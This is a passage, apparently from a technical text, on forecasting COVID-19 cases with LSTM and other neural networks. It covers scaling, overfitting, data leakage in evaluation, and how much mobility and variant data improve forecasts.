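Finally, the modeller reverses the scaling. If the network's output for the seventh day is 0.36, the forecast is 0.36 × 395 + 5, or about 147 cases a day. The seventh day's trailing average covers exactly the seven days of the forecast horizon, so multiplying it by 7 gives the week's total. If this forecast was for week 3, its total of 1,030 would be 2.5% below the 1,057 reported cases.

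If the series was log-transformed, the modeller also has to exponentiate the output, so a given output error changes the forecast by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed number of cases. With plain min-max scaling, an output that is 0.05 too high adds 20 cases at any level of incidence. With the log transform, it adds 24%, which is 30 cases at an average of 126 and more than 200 at an average of 900.

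### Too few examples

A COVID-LSTM network has roughly 54,000 parameters, 52,224 of them in its two LSTM layers, which is far more than one region's data can determine. A year of daily data, cut into windows with 14 days of input and one day of output, gives 365 − 14 = 351 examples, or about one for every 150 parameters.

The 351 windows hold less information than their number suggests, because consecutive windows share 13 of their 14 input days. Only 24 windows fit into the year without overlapping, and if the year had two waves, the training data contain only two peaks. However, the parameter count overstates the risk of overfitting, because early stopping keeps a network from using all of its flexibility. Large networks can forecast well with fewer examples than parameters, but a modeller cannot assume that a particular network will.

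The simplest way to reduce overfitting is to use a smaller network. A network with one LSTM layer of eight units, case counts as the only input and a single output has 329 parameters. Dropout during training also makes the network less likely to memorise particular weeks.

Another remedy is to train several networks from different random starting weights and take the mean or median of their forecasts. If the random part of each network's error has a standard deviation of 20 cases and is independent of the others, averaging ten networks reduces that standard deviation to about 6. COVID-LSTM takes the median of ten networks. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the networks share, such as those caused by an unforeseen new variant.

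Retraining every week adds the latest data, which may be the only data from the current wave. The modeller must still decide how much of the past to keep. Old waves supply more examples, but people's behaviour and immunity were different then. Lyu and colleagues limit the series to 100 observations, which favours recent data but leaves fewer examples. With a 12-day window and a 28-day horizon, each region contributes only 61, and some of those are needed for validation.

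### Pooling large and small regions

Pooling, which trains one network on many regions at once, is the remedy that adds the most data. Fifty regions with 351 windows each supply 17,550 examples. Together they provide less than 50 times as much information as one region's examples, because neighbouring regions often go through the same wave in the same weeks. But regions also differ in when the wave arrives and how high it rises, and training on regions that were hit early can improve forecasts for a region that is hit late.

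Pooling makes scaling harder. Suppose a city averages 2,000 cases a day and a rural county averages 20. A 10% error is 200 cases in the city and two in the county. Squared, these errors add 40,000 and 4 to the loss, so a network trained on raw counts learns almost entirely from the city. Using one min-max scale for both does not help, because if the scale runs from 0 to 4,000, a county wave that rises from 5 cases to 40 moves the input only from 0.001 to 0.01.

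Scaling each region by its own minimum and maximum gives the county as much weight as the city, but the county's counts are much noisier. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, chance alone typically moves a daily count of 20 by about 22% and a count of 2,000 by about 2%. With equal weights, much of the training therefore goes into fitting noise. Rates per 100,000 people have the same problem because they correct for population but not for chance. Separate scales also treat regions inconsistently if their epidemics started at different times. In a county that has never had more than ten cases a day, ten is scaled to 1, and a later wave of 60 cases a day would be about six times the highest value in the county's training data.

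Taking logarithms of the case counts is a reasonable compromise for medium and large regions, since a 10% error then adds about the same amount to the loss in each region. For small regions, a negative binomial loss may be better because it allows for larger relative noise at low counts. The modeller can also include population as an input, as Du and colleagues do, so that the network's forecasts can depend on the size of the region.

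Zeros are also a problem in small places, where they can mean that nobody tested positive or that nobody reported. Lucas and colleagues removed every training example containing a week with no new cases, which discards reporting gaps but also some weeks that truly had no new cases. They reported MAPE only for the 50 most populous counties, since the percentage error is infinite when the observed value is zero and the forecast is not.

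### Mistakes that make accuracy look better than it is

A fair test gives the model only the information a forecaster would have had on the day of the forecast. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines data leakage as using information to develop a model that would not be available when making the prediction. With a case series, leakage can happen at almost every step.

**Random splits.** If a modeller puts a random 80% of windows in the training set and the rest in the test set, 96% of the test windows have a neighbour in the training set that starts one day earlier or later. With a seven-day horizon, that neighbour shares six of the test window's seven target days, so a network that has memorised its training data can reproduce most of the test window's target values.

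Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured a milder version of this mistake. They trained LSTMs on 1,462 days of temperature data and compared cutting the windows before dividing the data with cutting them afterward. With a single split, cutting first usually lowered the apparent error by less than 5%, which makes sense because few windows straddle a boundary. The difference reached 20.5% with ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the series into ten blocks and tests on each in turn after training on the other nine. Even when the windows were cut after the division, cross-validation trained on blocks that came after the test block, so the comparison may understate how far the apparent error falls below that of a real forecast. Case counts could also behave differently from temperature, which repeats much the same cycle every year.

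**Scaling with the test period's maximum.** If the town's later wave peaks at 900 and the modeller scales the whole year at once, the value 1 stands for a peak that has not happened yet. The harm depends on the output layer. Some networks limit their output to between 0 and 1, so with correct scaling they could never forecast more than the training maximum of 400. The leaked maximum raises that limit to 900, the height of the coming wave. With an unbounded output, the leak probably helps the forecast only a little, but taking the minimum and maximum from the training days alone requires no extra work.

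A centred seven-day average covers three days on each side of a date. In the invented town, the trailing average for the Sunday of week 2 is 126, while the centred one is 139 because it includes the Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday of week 3. A network trained on the centred average therefore has information about three of the seven days it is supposed to predict. Plotting software often centres averages by default, and a modeller who downloads a smoothed series may not notice that it is centred.

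Trailing averages are safe as inputs, but as targets they are easy to predict at short horizons. On the Sunday of week 2, a forecaster who expects Monday's count to match last Monday's predicts 144 cases. The town reports 173, so the forecast is 17% too low. If the target is Monday's seven-day average, the same forecast implies an average of 126, only 3% below the actual 130, because six of the seven days are already known. Averaging also removes reporting noise from the outcome. COVID-LSTM's one-week forecasts had an MAE of 87 cases per county when Lucas and colleagues scored them against raw counts, and 63 when they used smoothed counts.

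**Cumulative counts.** The cumulative total is the number of cases since the epidemic began, and most of it is already known on the day of the forecast. Suppose a country has had 500,000 cases and reports another 35,000 in the following week. A model that predicted 17,500 has missed half of them. Its forecast of the cumulative total is 517,500 against a true 535,000, an error of just 3.3%. In general,

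$$\text{cumulative error (\%)} = \text{error in new cases (\%)} \times \frac{\text{new cases}}{\text{cumulative total}}$$

A forecast of no further cases would have had an error of 6.5%. The percentage error also tends to shrink as the epidemic goes on, because the total number of cases can only grow.

This probably explains some of the most impressive results from 2020. In their survey of earlier LSTM papers, Rashed and Hirata list errors of 3 to 5% for total cases in India, 2.41% for cumulative cases in Isfahan, Iran, and less than 6% for cumulative cases in Russia, Peru and Iran. They warn that these figures are not comparable with errors in daily cases. Their own model had average errors of 16.1 to 22.6% for daily cases in large Japanese regions, which does not necessarily make it a worse model.

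**Revised data.** Even with a chronological split, using finalized counts can make a model look more accurate than it is. *Forecasting* calls such a test "pseudo real time". *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) describes simulated real-time forecasting, which instead uses the data as they stood on each date.

Using corrected data in a retrospective test can make a model look more accurate than it would have been in real time. Aygün and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that ERA, a Google system in which language models write and improve forecasting programs, had beaten the official US ensemble at predicting COVID-19 hospital admissions. Its weighted interval score (WIS), a measure of forecast error, was 11% lower for the 2024/25 season. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) grouped the same forecasts by how much the last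 available data point was later revised. The two models were equally accurate where the revision was at most 1%, but ERA's score was 31% better where it was more than 25%. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week supplied 20% of ERA's total advantage. In those weeks the ensemble had worked from misleading early figures, while ERA had the corrected ones. The reported 11% improvement came almost entirely from this difference in data, though a revised version of ERA later did very well in real time.

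Choosing settings by their error on the test set tends to make the network look more accurate than it is. Suppose a modeller tries 20 combinations of window length and network size, all with a true error of 20%. If the test errors vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the lowest will be about 16.3% on average. Settings tested on the same weeks share much of this chance variation, so the real effect is usually smaller.

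Lucas and colleagues chose the window for COVID-LSTM by cross-validation on part of the training data, which favoured the current week plus nine earlier ones. When they later compared window lengths on the evaluation period, ten earlier weeks gave a slightly lower MAE, 86.05 instead of 87.29. They kept the original window, noting that nobody could have made that comparison before the outcomes were known.

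The same rule applies to choosing covariates. A modeller who keeps only the mobility or weather series that correlate best with cases over the whole year has already used data from the test period. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends repeating the selection within each training set. A model that still beats chance when the outcomes are shuffled is one warning sign it gives.

### How common are these mistakes?

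*An evaluation of prospective COVID-19 modelling studies in the USA* (Nixon, Jindal and colleagues, 2022) examined 136 papers, 63 of which made forecasts for up to four weeks ahead. Of these 63, 47 measured accuracy on later data that the model had not seen. Thirty-nine showed forecasts from only a single date, and 14 covered more than two months. Among the 47 that tested on unseen data, seven compared the model with a simple baseline and six checked whether its forecast ranges were accurate.

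These papers came from journals in the top tenth of their fields or from teams in the Forecast Hub, so the wider literature may well be worse. The sample covers more than neural networks, with 64 papers using compartmental models and 59 using statistical models, which include machine learning. The audit does not count most kinds of leakage, partly because many papers described their evaluation too briefly to tell whether leakage had occurred.

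Reviews of other diseases report similar results. *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease* found that only three of 19 population-level forecasting studies explicitly reported a test on later data. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, which covers models for individual patients with a torn aorta, checked for leakage. Of 32 studies that scaled their data, 25 did not state that the scaling used the training set alone. Of 15 studies with time-dependent data, 12 used random cross-validation. Those rates may not apply to epidemic forecasting, but the software and working habits are much the same.

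Poor reporting was a known problem before COVID-19. *A systematic review and evaluation of Zika virus forecasting and prediction research* found that only 43% of studies fully reported the uncertainty of their estimates. Pollett and colleagues developed the EPIFORGE guidelines to improve such reporting, starting from a draft list of 20 items. Forty-six modellers and users of forecasts rated the items from 1 to 10 in three rounds in late 2019. Items averaging at least 8 went into the checklist, and the doubtful ones were settled at a meeting in January 2020.

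Several EPIFORGE items are directly relevant to leakage. Authors should describe how they processed the data and validated the model, how many models they considered at each stage, and whether they could see the test data while doing so. They should also justify the horizon and, where possible, compare the results with a benchmark. EPIFORGE only sets standards for reporting, so a paper that openly describes a random split or an error on cumulative counts can still satisfy the relevant items. Readers can then use that disclosure to discount the result.

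## How much does mobility data add?

When people start staying at home, reported cases take a week or more to reflect the change, because those infected earlier are still developing symptoms and getting tested. Phones record the change on the day it happens, so many forecasters added mobility data to the case counts in their COVID-19 models. The mobility data helped most in the spring of 2020, when lockdowns changed behaviour abruptly. Later results are weaker and less consistent.

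### What the data measure

Google's *Community Mobility Reports* (2022) covered six categories of place: retail and recreation, groceries and pharmacies, parks, transit stations, workplaces and homes. Each daily figure is a percentage change from the median for that day of the week between 3 January and 6 February 2020 (Jewell, Futoma and colleagues, *It's complicated*, 2021). If a county's workplaces normally had 1,000 visitors on a Monday and now have 400, the figure is −60%. This baseline removes the weekly cycle but not the seasons, so park visits in northern countries tend to rise above it every summer, even without an epidemic.

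Apple counted requests for directions in its Maps app. According to the data catalogue MIDAS, Facebook's owner, Meta, offered data on how much people moved around compared with a baseline period, and what share of them stayed within a small area all day.

Other data describe the links between places. According to DTU's *Movement Maps*, Facebook measured flows between areas by dividing each day into three eight-hour windows and counting the users who spent most of one window in one area and most of the next in another. Facebook's Social Connectedness Index measures how likely people in two areas are to be friends on the site, so it hardly changes from week to week. COVID-LSTM uses this index and Facebook's movement data.

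All of these are indirect measures of contact, since a phone's location doesn't show whether its owner wore a mask or met anyone.

Early in the pandemic, mobility fell before transmission did. *Public transit mobility as a leading indicator of COVID-19 transmission* tracked users of a public transit app in 40 cities, whose mobility fell by 90% during March 2020. Transmission fell two to three weeks later. In most cities, people began travelling less before the government acted. *Evaluating the policy of closing bars and restaurants in Cataluña* cites a US study in which the effect on case growth took at least 9 to 12 days to appear. Household infections probably lengthen this delay, since people infected just before a lockdown can still infect those they live with.

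### How mobility enters each kind of model

An LSTM takes mobility as an extra input channel. The daily input becomes a pair of numbers, the case count $c_t$ and the mobility figure $m_t$, and every gate gets a weight for each. For a single unit, the input gate is then

$$i_t = \sigma(w_c c_t + w_m m_t + u h_{t-1} + b)$$

The modeller doesn't have to specify the delay between movement and cases, because the input window contains the mobility figure for each past day and training determines how much each one matters. However, each mobility series adds four weights per unit, three for the gates and one for the candidate. The eight-unit network would grow from 329 parameters to 361 with one series, or 521 with all six Google categories, and it would have to learn them all from the same few waves.

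The six categories also overlap heavily. When Jewell and colleagues put retail and workplace mobility into one regression, the model associated more shopping with fewer infections for most of the year, which makes no sense. They therefore combined the six series into one, which kept just over 60% of the variation.

A compartmental model uses mobility to adjust $\beta$. Nouvellet, Bhatia and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission*, use an equation for $R_t$ that translates, while nearly everyone is susceptible, into

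$$\beta(t) = \beta_0\, e^{-k(1 - m_t)}$$

Here $m_t$ is mobility as a share of its normal level, and $k$ measures how strongly transmission responds to it. Their own model has no compartments, and they fit it to deaths. They estimate that mobility in the UK initially had to fall by 43% to bring $R_t$ down to 1. In the million-person city, where $\beta_0 = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the same fall brings $R_t$ to 1 if $k$ is about 2.55. A 20% fall in mobility then lowers $\beta$ to 0.18, and infections grow by 8% a day instead of 20%.

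This approach needs much less data than an LSTM because the modeller chooses the shape of the relationship and estimates only its strength. Mobility changes transmission immediately in the equation, and the rest of the model produces the delay before case counts change.

### The same network with and without mobility

The most direct test is to train one network twice, with and without the mobility series. In *Spatio-temporal prediction of the COVID-19 pandemic in US counties*, Nikparvar, Rahman and colleagues (2021) did this with weekly data from all counties in the 48 contiguous states. They pooled the counties to train a single LSTM, which took three weeks of data and forecast the next four. Their mobility series, from the company SafeGraph, measured foot traffic to the outlets of 5,500 national brands. SafeGraph's data covered about 18 million devices, or 5 to 6% of the US population.

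Adding foot traffic data lowered the root mean squared error for new cases by 24%, from 224 to 170. The Forecast Hub's ensemble had an error of 160 over the same weeks. For deaths, adding the data raised the error from 3.4 to 4.1. Nikparvar and colleagues suggest that the three-week window, which they had tuned to new cases, was too short for deaths.

The 24% figure comes from one four-week test ending on 12 September 2020 and mostly reflects large counties. The mobility model also had smaller errors in weeks three and four than in week one. Errors normally grow with the forecast horizon, so this suggests that the result depends partly on the month tested.

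A longer test gave a less encouraging result. Hssayeni, Chala and colleagues (2021), in *The forecast of COVID-19 spread risk at the county level*, predicted total new cases over the next two weeks in 531 of the more densely populated US counties. Their LSTM used Apple's driving data, case statistics and demographics. They trained it on 424 counties and validated it on the other 107, using data from February to July 2020 for both. In that period, adding mobility data raised the correlation between forecast and actual cases from about 0.7 to 0.8.

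Hssayeni and colleagues then tested the model on all 531 counties from August 2020 to January 2021, updating it every week. The correlation was 0.83 with mobility data and 0.82 without it, but the MAE was slightly worse with it, at 605 cases instead of 597. The MAE matters more here, because forecasts of half the true number would still have a perfect correlation. They suggest that mobility mattered less once people had learned to protect themselves in other ways, such as wearing masks.

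The largest gains come from Madrid. Muñoz-Organero (2022), in *Space-Distributed Traffic-Enhanced LSTM-Based Machine Learning Model for COVID-19 Incidence Forecasting*, forecast incidence in each city district one week ahead from the previous four weeks. The model reads the case series of the district and of its neighbours, together with an estimate of the traffic from each neighbour. For traffic from district $b$ to district $a$, this estimate is

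$$i_{ab} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_s i_s \frac{d_{sb}}{d_{ab}}$$

The sum covers the $N$ street sensors in $b$ that are closer to $a$ than to any other neighbouring district. Each term is a sensor's traffic $i_s$ multiplied by the sensor's distance from the centre of $b$ and divided by the distance between the centres of $a$ and $b$. Sensors near the border therefore get more weight, on the assumption that cars there are more likely to cross it.

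Muñoz-Organero compared this model with an LSTM given only the district's own case counts, using weekly data from July 2020 to March 2022. The table shows the results for three ways of choosing the test data.

| Test data | MAPE, own cases only | MAPE, with neighbours and traffic | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenths of the data | 62% | 25% | 4.4 times lower |
| One district at a time | 70% | 31% | 6.0 times lower |
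| The fifth wave | 68% | 36% | 2.4 times lower |

The larger model also uses cases in neighbouring districts, so these gains do not measure the value of traffic alone. A model with the neighbours' cases but no traffic would have separated the two effects. The first two tests are also easier than real forecasting, since the training data include other weeks or other districts from the same wave. Holding out the fifth wave is the most demanding test, although the network still trained on the sixth wave, which came later. In that test, the 2.4-fold reduction in squared error means the typical error was about 35% smaller. The simpler model may also be a weak baseline, because an error above 60% just one week ahead is large, even allowing for the small counts between waves that inflate the MAPE.

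In *Forecasting COVID-19 new cases using NBEATS deep learning and mobility data*, Nazir, Shorfuzzaman and colleagues (2026) trained another type of neural network, N-BEATS, with and without Google and Apple mobility data for the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil and Russia. The version with mobility data was again more accurate overall. The researchers averaged five training runs but did no significance tests, and warn that the relationship the model learned may be less reliable in later phases of the pandemic.

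### Mobility that has not happened yet

If movement affects reported cases exactly 14 days later, cases one week from now depend on movement a week ago, which the forecaster may already know, but cases three weeks from now depend on movement a week from now, which hasn't happened yet. Publication delays further limit how far ahead the data can help. When Nouvellet and colleagues wrote, Apple's data arrived two to four days late and Google's seven to ten. With a 14-day lag, a figure that is already ten days old can inform the forecast only four days ahead.

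Future mobility is unknown when a forecast is made, so a forecaster can predict it, hold it at its latest value or leave it out. Nikparvar and colleagues use a network that forecasts foot traffic recursively, along with cases and deaths. This is reasonable while behaviour changes slowly, but a network trained on past movement is unlikely to predict a new lockdown. Holding mobility constant also fails when a new lockdown begins.

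The models of Hssayeni and colleagues and Muñoz-Organero use mobility data only from before the forecast date. So does the Japanese LSTM in *Infectivity Upsurge by COVID-19 Viral Variants in Japan*, which forecasts the next 14 days from the previous 14. These models need no assumptions about future mobility, but any change in behaviour after the forecast date adds to the forecast error.

A retrospective study could also use phone mobility data from after the forecast date, which would be data leakage. None of the three LSTM comparisons did this. However, Hssayeni and colleagues used Apple's figures up to the forecast day, and the most recent of these would not have been available until a few days later.

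The contribution of mobility data is harder to judge in *Public mobility data enables COVID-19 forecasting and management*, which used a simpler statistical model to forecast 7 to 10 days ahead. For Los Angeles, the model projected 30,716 cases by 15 April 2020 without mobility data, apparently as a cumulative total, and 12,650 with it. The actual number was 10,496. The mobility inputs were "current and lagged". If "current" includes the days being forecast, some of the improvement comes from data that would not have been available when the forecast was made.

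Researchers can avoid these problems by delaying each data series in the test by as long as it was delayed in practice. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* does this, delaying Google search data by two days and case reports by seven.

Past mobility data may be useful even at long horizons. Du and colleagues found that mobility and survey data helped their LSTM most there, perhaps because recent case counts already contain most of the information needed to forecast the next week or two.

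### Why the link weakened

Nouvellet and colleagues studied 52 countries up to October 2020 and allowed the relationship between mobility and transmission to change once in each. It changed in 42 of them, typically as strict controls ended. Mobility explained a median of 74% of the variation in transmission before the change and 30% afterwards. In the UK, an 18% fall in mobility was later enough to bring $R_t$ down to 1, compared with 43% before the change. A model that had kept the spring relationship would have predicted too many infections as people began to move around again.

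The relationship between mobility and infection growth also varied by place. Jewell and colleagues, who work at Apple, analysed 2,951 US counties from February 2020 to February 2021 and found that it was strongest in the most populous counties in the first 13 weeks. New York had a strong association early on, Green Bay in Wisconsin had one later, and San Francisco never did. Their model explained only 26% of the variation in weekly infection growth, even with a separate mobility effect for each metropolitan area and each 13-week period. They conclude that mobility is not a reliable leading indicator.

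A linear regression like theirs could miss a nonlinear relationship that an LSTM might learn. In *The limits of human mobility traces to predict the spread of COVID-19*, Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2023) used transfer entropy, which does not assume a linear relationship. It measures how much the past of one series reduces uncertainty about another, beyond what the second series' own past provides. They applied it to more than 200 regions of Austria, France, Italy and Spain from September 2020 to July 2021.

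Movement within a small area provided significant information about future cases in at most 11% of provinces at any delay tested, from two to eight weeks. Longer movements within a province did so in at most 27%. Past cases, tested as a check, provided significant information about deaths two weeks later in 79% of provinces, so the method can detect a strong relationship even in such short series. Facebook's estimates of how often users were in the same place at the same time were informative in more provinces than movement was, up to 35% at a delay of six weeks. Six weeks is rather long for contact to affect reported cases directly, and the result may partly reflect the timing of restrictions.

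The most common explanation is that the same trip became less risky as people wore masks and kept their distance. *Correlations of mobility and Covid-19 transmission in global data* (Bergman and Fishman, 2023) supports this explanation with data from 99 countries. A 10-point fall in mobility was associated with an average drop of 0.05 to 0.07 in $R_t$, and the association was weaker where governments required face coverings.

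The mobility measures also became less consistent with one another. During the first lockdowns they all moved together, so almost any one could stand in for contact between people. Jewell and colleagues found that the correlation between SafeGraph's and Google's measures weakened as life returned towards normal. Nazir and colleagues point out that vaccination, immunity from infection and new variants then changed how much transmission a given level of movement produced.

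The early relationship may also have looked stronger than it was. Americans began wearing masks in April 2020, when mobility was at its lowest, so in a model without mask data, some of the effect of masks can appear to be an effect of mobility.

Still, a sudden change in movement can have a large effect on transmission. In February 2019, a snowstorm closed schools and workplaces in Seattle, and visits to schools fell by more than 75%. In *Impacts of human mobility on the citywide transmission dynamics*, Perofsky, Hansen and colleagues (2024) compared the two weeks before the snow began with the two weeks after. The reproduction numbers of respiratory syncytial virus, adenovirus and enterovirus fell by 33 to 40%, and those of influenza A and seasonal coronaviruses fell by 10 to 19%, but two other groups of viruses spread faster.

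Perofsky and colleagues studied 18 viruses over four years and found that mobility was most predictive when behaviour changed dramatically and at the start of epidemic waves. During Seattle's stay-at-home period, changes in mobility came after changes in SARS-CoV-2 transmission, perhaps because people responded to news of the outbreak. Once behaviour is steady, recent case counts already reflect its effect on transmission, so mobility data adds little.

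*The role of inter-regional mobility in forecasting SARS-CoV-2 transmission* found a similar pattern in the Netherlands. Data on commuting between regions clearly improved the fit of a statistical model until the partial lockdown of 14 October 2020. For the rest of the year, when the government was urging people to work from home, the data made little difference.

### After the free data ended

Forecasters can no longer get current mobility data from Apple, Meta or Google, the three big public sources. According to *Replacing discontinued Big Tech mobility reports* (Finazzi, 2023), Apple discontinued its reports on 14 April 2022 and took them offline. The last file in Meta's *Movement Range Maps* (2020) runs to 22 May 2022. Google stopped updating its reports on 15 October 2022 but left the old data online. SafeGraph, which gave researchers free access during the pandemic, now requires a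 subscription.

Replacing Google's mobility figures may not take a huge sample. Finazzi used location data from an earthquake-warning app to estimate how far people travelled each day in 17 countries and what share of them stayed put. These estimates generally correlated well with Google's figures (above 0.7) once the app covered about one person in 10,000. They may not improve case forecasts, though, since Google's figures helped little after the first wave.

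Newer studies of COVID-19 either use the archived mobility data, as Nazir and colleagues do, or choose other covariates. In *Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Komodromos, Malialis and Kolios (2025) forecast cases in Cyprus from past infections, hospital data, vaccinations, weather and government restrictions, using decision trees and a classical statistical model instead of an LSTM. Individual restrictions stayed the same for long periods and contributed little, so the researchers kept only an overall index of strictness. Such an index can partly replace mobility data, and governments often announce new rules in advance. But it would have missed the voluntary fall in travel before official measures in most of the 40 cities.

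Search data, wastewater samples and emergency visits are other possible substitutes. Wastewater and emergency visits measure infections that have already happened, so they can give less warning than a change in contact would. But their link to cases does not depend on how risky an average trip is, although it can change with immunity, new variants and testing habits.

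## How much does the variant mix add?

A new variant can spread quickly while total cases are still falling, because the old variant's decline hides the new one's growth. If an old variant causes 1,000 cases a day and shrinks by 3% daily, while a new one causes 50 and grows by 8% daily, total cases fall from 1,050 to 1,024 the next day.

| Day | Old variant | New variant | Total | New variant's share |
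|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 | 5% |
| 7 | 808 | 86 | 894 | 10% |
| 14 | 653 | 147 | 800 | 18% |
| 21 | 527 | 252 | 779 | 32% |
| 42 | 278 | 1,267 | 1,545 | 82% |

The total falls until day 19 and doesn't pass its starting level until day 35. On day 14, a forecaster who has only the totals knows that cases fell by about 11% in the past week. If that decline continued, there would be about 510 cases a day four weeks later, a third of the true figure. A forecaster who has both series can extend each separately and forecast 1,545.

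As long as both growth rates hold, the new variant's share $p$ follows a regular pattern:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{1+g_{\text{new}}}{1+g_{\text{old}}}\right)^t$$

The left side is the ratio of new-variant cases to old-variant cases. Here it grows by a factor of 1.08/0.97, or about 11.3% a day, and doubles about every 6.5 days. If a city doubles its testing, both counts double and the ratio stays the same, so the share is less sensitive to testing than the case count is. *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency* (Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford, 2024) evaluates models that estimate such growth advantages and use them to forecast variant shares.

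A variant's share of cases isn't enough to predict a wave. The ratio of new-variant to old-variant cases would rise almost as fast if the new variant were shrinking by 1% a day and the old one by 11%, even though total cases would be falling. Forecasters therefore multiply the total case count by each variant's share to get a separate case series for each variant.

In March 2021 the Alpha variant caused a rebound of this kind in Germany and Poland. Control measures had been fairly stable, which normally makes forecasting easier. But *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which evaluated 15 models in real time, lists the rebound among the changes that were hard to predict.

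### Forecasting the Alpha wave without variant data

In *Infectivity Upsurge by COVID-19 Viral Variants in Japan*, Rashed and Hirata measured how much a new variant can disrupt an LSTM's forecasts. Their network used 14 days of data to forecast daily cases for the next 14 days in six prefectures. Its inputs were past cases, mobility, weather, and markers for working days and states of emergency, but no data on variants. They trained it on 15 successive periods, each a week longer than the last, and tested each version on the four weeks after its training period.

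Alpha reached Japan in December 2020 and became common in March 2021. The table shows the average percentage error for four non-overlapping test periods.

| Test period (2021) | Tokyo | Osaka | Fukuoka | All six prefectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January – 23 February | 22.7% | 21.7% | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| 24 February – 23 March | 11.3% | 24.8% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| 24 March – 20 April | 17.2% | 52.7% | 55.3% | 40.0% |
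| 21 April – 18 May | 24.0% | 7.6% | 36.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the spring forecasts were too low. Rashed and Hirata estimate that daily cases were 20 to 40% higher than expected once Alpha spread, and that the reproduction number rose by up to 20%. The network needed about four weeks of new data to adjust. By the last test period, which ended on 1 June, the average error was back to 20.5%.

The evidence that Alpha caused these errors is mostly their timing. It is strongest in Osaka and neighbouring Hyogo, which reported the most Alpha cases, but other prefectures fit less well. Kyoto's error reached 59% in the four weeks to 23 March, although it reported few Alpha cases then. Variant data might reduce these errors, but Rashed and Hirata did not test a version of the network that used it.

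### One case series per variant

Du and colleagues ran that test for US states. Their LSTM forecasts one week at a time, in four stages. At each stage, one branch predicts cases or deaths and another predicts the covariates that change over time, such as mobility. Both sets of predictions become inputs to the next stage, so errors carry over, as in any recursive forecast.

Du and colleagues first evaluated the network without variant data, over 52 weeks from August 2020 to August 2021. Its average percentage errors were 22%, 32%, 44% and 57% at one, two, three and four weeks ahead. At the longer horizons, errors were larger in the Midwest, where the autumn 2020 wave came early. They trained the network on all states together, and they suggest that its forecasts followed the trend in most of the country.

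Du and colleagues also compared the LSTM with the Forecast Hub's ensemble, which they call the CDC ensemble, after sorting the weeks in each state into five groups by growth rate. When cases were rising fast, the LSTM was more accurate over 60% of the time at every horizon. It was slightly better when cases were rising slowly or falling fast, and worse when they were flat or falling slowly. Both models had their smallest errors in stable periods, so the LSTM did better when forecasting was harder. But the ensemble's forecasts were made in real time, while the LSTM's were made retrospectively, using only the data available on each date.

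Du and colleagues also tested different sets of inputs. A version with only epidemiological data, such as cases, deaths, hospitalisations and vaccinations, did worst. Adding mobility data helped, as did adding a survey about COVID-like symptoms in people's communities. Weather data improved forecasts from February to August 2021 but not before, and the best version over the whole year left out weather. Du and colleagues compared the inputs on the same weeks they used to evaluate the forecasts, so their choice of inputs benefited from hindsight.

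The variant test covered 39 states that had sequenced at least 5% of reported cases between May and August 2021. The network received separate case series for Delta, Alpha and Gamma, and a fourth for all other variants. In most of these states, the variant data began to improve forecasts within two weeks of Delta's average share passing 15%. For forecasts made between 20 June and 25 July, roughly when Delta replaced Alpha, the LSTM with variant data beat both the ensemble and the same LSTM without variant data. The gain was largest for forecasts three and four weeks ahead, as the two-variant example would suggest. During the Omicron wave, variant data began to improve forecasts two weeks after most states had reported their first Omicron cases.

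The advantage disappeared once one variant reached 100% of cases, and the LSTM with variant data then did worse than the other two models. Du and colleagues suggest this happened because the series for the old variants suddenly dropped to zero and the network needed time to adapt. When they measured each input's influence on the forecasts, the new variant's case series had the most influence while that variant was replacing the old one, but little just after the variant was discovered or once it had taken over. Variant data may therefore work best when forecasters include it only during a takeover.

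In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) tested variant data over a longer period, from June 2020 to December 2022. They trained four versions of a transformer, a newer type of neural network, on other respiratory diseases, simulated outbreaks or both. None of the training data came from COVID-19. They then gave each version either total cases or a separate series for each variant. With separate series, the network forecast each variant by itself, and the researchers added up random draws from those forecasts to get a range for the total.

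Forecasting the variants separately lowered both the MAE and the WIS for all four versions. The most accurate combination had a WIS 37% below that of the persistence baseline. Separating the variants helped mainly around the peaks of waves and while cases were falling. At the peak of the first Omicron wave in New Mexico, for example, the networks predicted flat or slightly falling cases from the totals, but correctly predicted a steep drop from the variant series. When cases were rising or about to rise, the two kinds of input performed similarly, though totals tended to give a slightly lower MAE.

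This result is weaker for early warning than Du and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that the longer test includes waves without a variant takeover, such as the one in autumn 2020. Another is that the transformer forecasts each variant in each state from that series alone. It therefore has little data to extrapolate from when a variant has few local cases, whereas an LSTM trained on all states can learn from the states where Delta arrived first.

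Some studies deal with variants without using the variant mix. Sheikhi and Kowsari (2023), in *Time series forecasting of COVID-19 infections and deaths in Alpha and Delta*, trained and tested networks on the periods when Alpha or Delta was dominant in Iran, Asia and the world. Their main comparison used cumulative counts, which make percentage errors look small. Each network's training and test data came from the same variant's period, so the comparison doesn't show how the networks would handle one variant replacing another.

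### Sequences arrive late

A laboratory has to receive a positive sample, sequence it and publish the result before a forecaster can use it. In the US data that Du and colleagues used, this took 26 days on average, but they assumed seven days in their test. Osthus and colleagues ignored the delay and acknowledge that nobody could have made their variant-based forecasts in real time.

On day 26 of the two-variant example, the new variant's true share is 45% and total cases have been rising for a week. A forecaster with a seven-day delay knows that the share was 28% on day 19, while one with a 26-day delay knows only the 5% share from day 0. Omicron went from zero to 100% of US cases in about a month, half the time Delta took, so an average delay of 26 days would have lasted for most of its takeover. The Omicron result therefore depends the most on the assumed delay.

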